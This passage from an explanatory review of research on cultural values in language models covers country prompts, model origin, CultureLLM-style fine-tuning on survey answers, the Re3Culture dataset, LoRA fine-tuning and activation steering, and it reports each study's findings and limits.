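This distinction helps reconcile Lu and colleagues with their critics. Changing the language worked best on individualism, the Hofstede dimension closest to what they tested. GPT-4o's individualism scores in the 11 languages had a correlation of 0.79 with the scores of the matching countries. For Qwen the correlation was −0.25, so it tended to give more individualist answers in the languages of less individualist countries. A researcher who tested GPT on individualism would find a convincing effect of language, while one who averaged over many models and subjects would find very little. Noise in the survey answers probably adds to the disagreement, since each correlation uses only 11 countries.

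### What country prompts bring out

Naming a country in the prompt moves models' answers toward those of its people more often than using its language does, but the answers can reflect an outsider's picture of the country. Only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work as one of the most important qualities for children to learn, the lowest share among the 11 countries. Models chose it 51% of the time when Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked in Japanese, and 73% when they asked in English for a Japanese person's view. When asked to answer as a Dutch person about an ideal job, Google's Gemini proposed organising bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields.

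Egypt was one of the few places outside the favoured four where country prompts clearly weakened the usual lean. When the researchers asked in English for an Arab perspective, the correlation with Egyptian respondents rose to 0.48, from 0.26 with Arabic alone, and the correlation with Americans fell from 0.69 to 0.47. The same answers correlated more strongly with those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62), who are not Arabs. This may mean that the models were drawing on a general idea of Muslim societies, although the comparison is uneven because the survey didn't ask Egyptians four of the questions. For India, an English country prompt produced a slightly lower correlation with Indian respondents than Hindi alone (0.20 against 0.25), and its answers correlated at 0.72 with those of Americans.

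Having a Chinese developer doesn't seem to be an advantage here either. In the World Values Survey part of *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, telling models that they were Chinese moved American models towards Chinese respondents slightly more than it moved Chinese models. But on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, models responded better when they were told they had their own developers' nationality.

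Earlier experiments with country prompts and languages also disagree. Cao and colleagues (2023), whom Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite, found that an early ChatGPT matched a country's Hofstede scores better when prompted in the local language. Researchers at Anthropic found no consistent gain from using Russian, Turkish or Chinese. Newer models generally follow country prompts better, so the age of the models may explain some of the disagreement.

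### Where origin does make a difference

Some studies do find differences by country of origin. Buyl and colleagues (2024) had models describe political figures in their own words. According to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, the study found that Western models align more with Western values than Chinese models do. Language also had an effect, since the models were more favourable in Chinese to figures who support Chinese values. According to Haslett and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2024) found individualist values in GPT-3.5 and Gemini and collectivist values in the Chinese models ERNIE and ChatGLM-2. Two 2026 studies also report differences by origin, one by Kan and colleagues on autonomy and harmony and the other on debate statements.

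Liu and colleagues tested only two models from each country, and their human comparison group was 30 Chinese university students. Their result could reflect the choice of models, since any two models may differ for reasons unrelated to country of origin, such as size. This explanation is less likely for Buyl and colleagues, who tested at least ten models.

The topic of the question probably matters more than either prompt language or country of origin. Haslett and colleagues couldn't use the World Values Survey's questions on security and political regimes, because some of them lacked answers from Chinese respondents. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté left out World Values Survey questions that mention a particular country. The two broadest tests of origin therefore provide little evidence on the subjects where Chinese and American developers have the most reason to differ. China's government requires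 models to embody socialist values, which gives companies a much stronger incentive to control what their models write about politicians than what they write about divorce. A Chinese model could then defend the government's record and still answer like an American on casual sex. If so, models do converge on Western values in personal morality, but not on subjects where developers deliberately intervene.

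The format of the question is harder to rule out. A model can settle on a safe middle value when it picks a number from 1 to 10, but to describe a politician it has to decide which facts to mention. Questionnaires can also hide a developer's choices, because researchers usually discard refusals. For this reason, one of the main comparisons with the Chinese and American publics excluded ERNIE-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and three other models. Small changes in the instructions matter too. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté didn't tell GPT-4 to answer as a human, it sometimes called leisure very important and sometimes not at all important, explaining that an AI doesn't need it. To separate the effects of format and topic, researchers would have to ask the same models to rate political figures numerically and to discuss divorce in free text.

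## CultureLLM and other methods for training in local values

A country prompt leaves the model unchanged and often produces an outsider's picture of the country. Developers can instead fine-tune a model on a small set of examples so that local answers become its default. The Indian models discussed earlier are a poor test of this because their developers relied heavily on translated English instructions. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to use local people's own answers, took them from the World Values Survey.

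### How CultureLLM works

The researchers picked 50 of the survey's 294 questions, on subjects such as family, migration, street crime, science, religion, surveillance and elections. They built models for nine cultures, which they defined by language: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. For languages shared by several countries, they averaged the answers from a few of those countries, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic.

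One question asks people whether making their parents proud has been a main goal in their lives. Li and colleagues turned it into a multiple-choice question with options from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and paired it with the culture's average answer. GPT-4 then reworded the question in several ways, and a filter discarded versions that scored 0.8 or less for similarity in meaning to the original. A program replaced the words that could change with blanks, which left templates such as "The [x] to bring [x] to my parents". GPT-4 filled the blanks with synonyms, and the same filter was applied to the results. With five templates per question and two sentences per template, the 50 questions produced 500 new ones.

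Each new version of a question keeps the original answer, and only the answers differ between cultures. For example, the English model is trained to answer "disagree" when asked whether men make better political leaders than women, while the Arabic model is trained to answer "strongly agree."

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on these examples, at a cost of about $6 per model. They made one model for each culture and a single model, CultureLLM-One, for all nine. Because the single model had to learn nine answers to the same question, each example identified the model as a chatbot for a particular language. All the training text was in English.

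GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are American, and so is Llama 2, which the researchers used for a second version. CultureLLM therefore inherits what its American base model learned, and only the survey answers are local. This makes it a useful test of whether local additions are too weak to change a model, but it can't show how a model without American inputs would answer.

### What the tests measured

Li and colleagues evaluated the models on 60 datasets. On average, the nine separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5%, and performed about as well as GPT-4. CultureLLM-One beat GPT-3.5 by just over 4%. All of these models are now several generations old.

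Fifty-nine of the datasets test classification, such as deciding whether a tweet is offensive, a comment is hateful or an email is spam. Recognising an insult in Turkish takes knowledge of the language and of what Turks find offensive, but a model can do it without sharing Turkish views on religion or divorce. Spam detection has even less to do with values. One of the datasets for Korean culture consists of English-language posts from Reddit.

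Some of the gain may come from better classification. GPT-3.5 often hedged or replied that it couldn't judge a sentence without context, while CultureLLM usually gave a clear answer. Hundreds of multiple-choice examples could teach a model to give definite answers, whichever country the examples came from. Two other results fit this explanation. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others, but adding reworded versions, which contain no further information about the culture, improved results on most tasks. Some of the models also improved on BIG-Bench Hard, a test of general reasoning. Researchers could test the explanation by training a model on the same questions with another country's answers.

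The remaining dataset comes closer to testing values. GPT-4 wrote 65 open-ended questions on the survey's topics, and Gemini Pro judged whether CultureLLM's or GPT-3.5's answer better suited the culture. CultureLLM's score is its wins minus its losses, divided by 65. It was 0.62 for Korean and 0.22 for Arabic, but slightly negative for Turkish. The Korean model did best here even though it showed no clear gain in classification, so the two kinds of test evidently measure different things. However, Gemini's judgments of what suits Koreans are not evidence of what Koreans think. Neither kind of test compared the models' answers with those of survey respondents on questions outside the training set.

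Li and colleagues also compared CultureLLM with two regional models on detecting bias and spam in Chinese. CultureLLM's Chinese version scored 0.55, Taiwan-LLM 0.39 and SeaLLM 0.30. These results are weak evidence about regional models in general, since SeaLLM was built for Southeast Asia.

### Objections to training on survey answers

A single target answer hides disagreement within a country. Li and colleagues checked that the countries they combined gave consistent answers, and suggested separate models where they didn't. Neither step addresses differences within a country, such as those between old and young people, which can be large. In Yao and colleagues' study of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which used a questionnaire on ten basic values, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures.

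Training on fifty survey questions may also teach a model little beyond answering surveys. Li and colleagues justify using survey questions with a theory from psychology that people's attitudes are consistent with their behaviour. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the link is weak. They used each person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would put first in a given situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An AI model had sorted people's own descriptions of their values into the ten categories, which probably added some errors. But people's priorities also changed with the subject, and they gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and social justice but much less on personal life choices.

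Another objection is that a borrowed model, GPT-4, writes the examples. The risk is smaller here than with ordinary distilled data, because GPT-4 rewrites only the questions and doesn't influence the answers. It can still change a question's meaning, as in one of the paper's examples, where the goal of making one's parents proud becomes a hope to "bring vanity to my parents". Such mistakes may be uncommon, since 50 people with good English gave 100 pairs of questions an average similarity rating of 4.6 out of 5.

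### Asking people about particular situations

Yao and colleagues built their dataset, Re3Culture, to give developers a better target than survey averages. Participants chose questions they considered realistic, important and distinctive for their culture. For each one, they ranked the values that should guide the answer, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid. They did this once for their own views and once for what they believed their community expected. The dataset covers more than 6,000 questions.

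People provided this supervision, but American models still had some influence on it. GPT-5.2 screened the candidate questions before participants saw them, partly on whether AI models gave different answers when they played people from different cultures. This could have removed questions on which people disagree but models don't. Collecting the data also cost far more than fine-tuning CultureLLM. Each hour of a participant's time cost between $15 and $28.50, including recruitment and management.

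The researchers used Re3Culture to measure how well existing models represent the four populations. They tested five regional models: LLM-jp and Swallow from Japan, EXAONE and A.X from Korea, and SEA-LION from Southeast Asia. They compared these with nine general-purpose models from American and Chinese companies, and with 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B, each fine-tuned for one country on one of six earlier datasets, including CultureLLM's.

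Without instructions about culture, the models matched the four populations poorly. Telling them to answer as people from the target culture improved the match for both the general-purpose models and the regional and fine-tuned ones. Even then, a random sample of local people represented the population much better than any of these groups of models did. The models' simulated respondents were less varied than real ones, and their answers were usually closer to those of people under 45. The answers were also closer to what participants thought their community believed than to what participants believed themselves.

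This is evidence that neither regional development nor fine-tuning on survey answers is enough to reproduce local values. The study had no Western respondents, so it does not test whether the regional models answer like Westerners. The comparison also puts the Japanese and Korean models at a disadvantage, because the analysis used English questionnaires when it gave no cultural instruction. When it did give one, it used local-language questionnaires (except for Singapore), so some of the apparent benefit of the instruction could come from the change of language. Yao and colleagues trained no model on Re3Culture itself, so its value as training data is untested.

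### Fine-tuning for the groups a model represents worst

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to correct a model only where it was most wrong. They tested Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B on one World Values Survey question, which asks how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 personas, which combined a country, sex, age group and level of education. The countries were the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the latest survey didn't cover Poland.

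The researchers measured how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match those of real people in the same group:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |F<sub>people</sub>(k) − F<sub>model</sub>(k)|, for k = 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. If everyone in a group answers 1, a model that always answers 2 has a distance of 0.11, and one that always answers 10 has a distance of 1.

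Qwen was worst at representing its own country, with an average distance of 0.436 for Chinese personas, compared with 0.348 for American ones. On the question about God, it mostly answered 7 or 8, although 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. The average answer was 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States, so Qwen was closer to Americans on this question. But it erred towards religion, while the Western end of the cultural map is secular. A habit of giving respectful answers about God would explain this better than a general set of Western values.

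For Bielik and Qwen, the researchers then selected the five personas with the most clearly established errors, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They trained each model on the most common answers that people in those five groups gave to about 200 other survey questions, none of them about religion. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Training took less than 15 minutes per model. The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

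| Personas | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five targets | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese people | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved for all five of its targets, but its five worst personas after training were all older Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele explain that training pushed its answers up the scale for everyone. The shift helped with Americans and Slovaks, who are more religious on average, and hurt with the Chinese. It also weakens their conclusion that Bielik had learned how particular groups of Americans think, since a general tendency to choose higher numbers would have much the same effect.

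The Qwen result matters more for regional models because it was the only attempt to move a model towards a non-Western public. Training on Chinese answers made Qwen's answers less Chinese. The researchers suspect that its earlier preference training counteracted the change, or that the model was too small to learn from the examples, but they tested neither explanation. One failure with a small model and a single test question doesn't rule out the method, but it does show that training on a population's answers can make a model's answers less like theirs.

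### Steering a model's internal activations

Developers can also change a model's answers without training it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers add another list, called a steering vector, to these activations to push the model towards a certain kind of answer. Dang, Kieu and Masud used this technique in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) to move three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google around the cultural map.

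The researchers began by turning the map's ten survey questions into 600 situations that force a choice. For example, they turned the question of how important religion is into a choice about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Gemini wrote the drafts in English, and the researchers selected the final set. They used half of the situations to build the steering vectors and the other half for testing.

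To find the direction for secular values, they recorded a model's activations for the same situation followed by the secular choice and then by the traditional one. The average difference between the two is the steering vector v. During use, they changed the activations h in selected layers:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers chose the value that would bring the model closest to the position of Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam on the map. The vector contains no information about any country, so the method can move a model towards India's coordinates without teaching it anything about India.

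Steering strongly affected some models but had little effect on others, and it left performance on general tasks mostly intact. Moving a model along one axis also moved it along the other, whether the researchers used steering, prompts or both. Dang and colleagues found a similar connection between the axes in human survey data, so the models may have learned a real pattern. The connection is still a problem for a developer whose public doesn't fit the pattern, because an attempt to make a model treat religion as more important could also change its answers about homosexuality.

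The situations also provide a check on the questionnaires. With direct questions, up to 30% of the Llama model's responses were refusals, and 40% of Qwen's were 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. When they had to choose between two actions, all three models leaned further towards secular and self-expression values than they had in the questionnaire. Survey wording alone therefore probably doesn't explain the Western lean, though the English text could still contribute. The situations are an imperfect substitute for the survey, because among 65 Vietnamese people, direct answers significantly predicted choices on only six of the ten topics.

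### Large bodies of local text

All of these methods make a small change to a model that has already learned from a vast amount of other text. A more ambitious proposal is to pretrain models on large collections of untranslated writing by local people. Such text would contain arguments, jokes and advice that a questionnaire leaves out, and it wouldn't carry over the subjects and assumptions of English examples.

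Li and colleagues designed CultureLLM to avoid the cost of pretraining, but they take one of their results as a sign that large-scale pretraining data matters. GPT-3.5 learned better from their English examples than from translations into local languages, and they suggest that this is because the model was better at English. They also point out that few researchers can afford the computing power for pretraining, and that some cultures have too little text to collect.

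Training a model on text in a local language is unlikely to be enough to give it local values. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, a study by Jinnai found that a model did better after training on English text that reflected Japanese morals than after training on Japanese text that reflected Western ones. Web pages in a local language can include a lot of translated or imported material, so a developer would have to select text by who wrote it and for whom.

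The experiments described so far test the proposal only in part. Choenni and colleagues used very small models and little text, and the tests of Arabic-only models covered names and foods, not values. For a direct test, researchers would continue pretraining two copies of one base model, one on native text and the other on the same amount of translated English. They would then give both copies identical instruction and preference training and compare their answers with those of the local public. Sarvam AI's switch to training from scratch offers a rougher comparison, because the company also changed its data for the later training stages.
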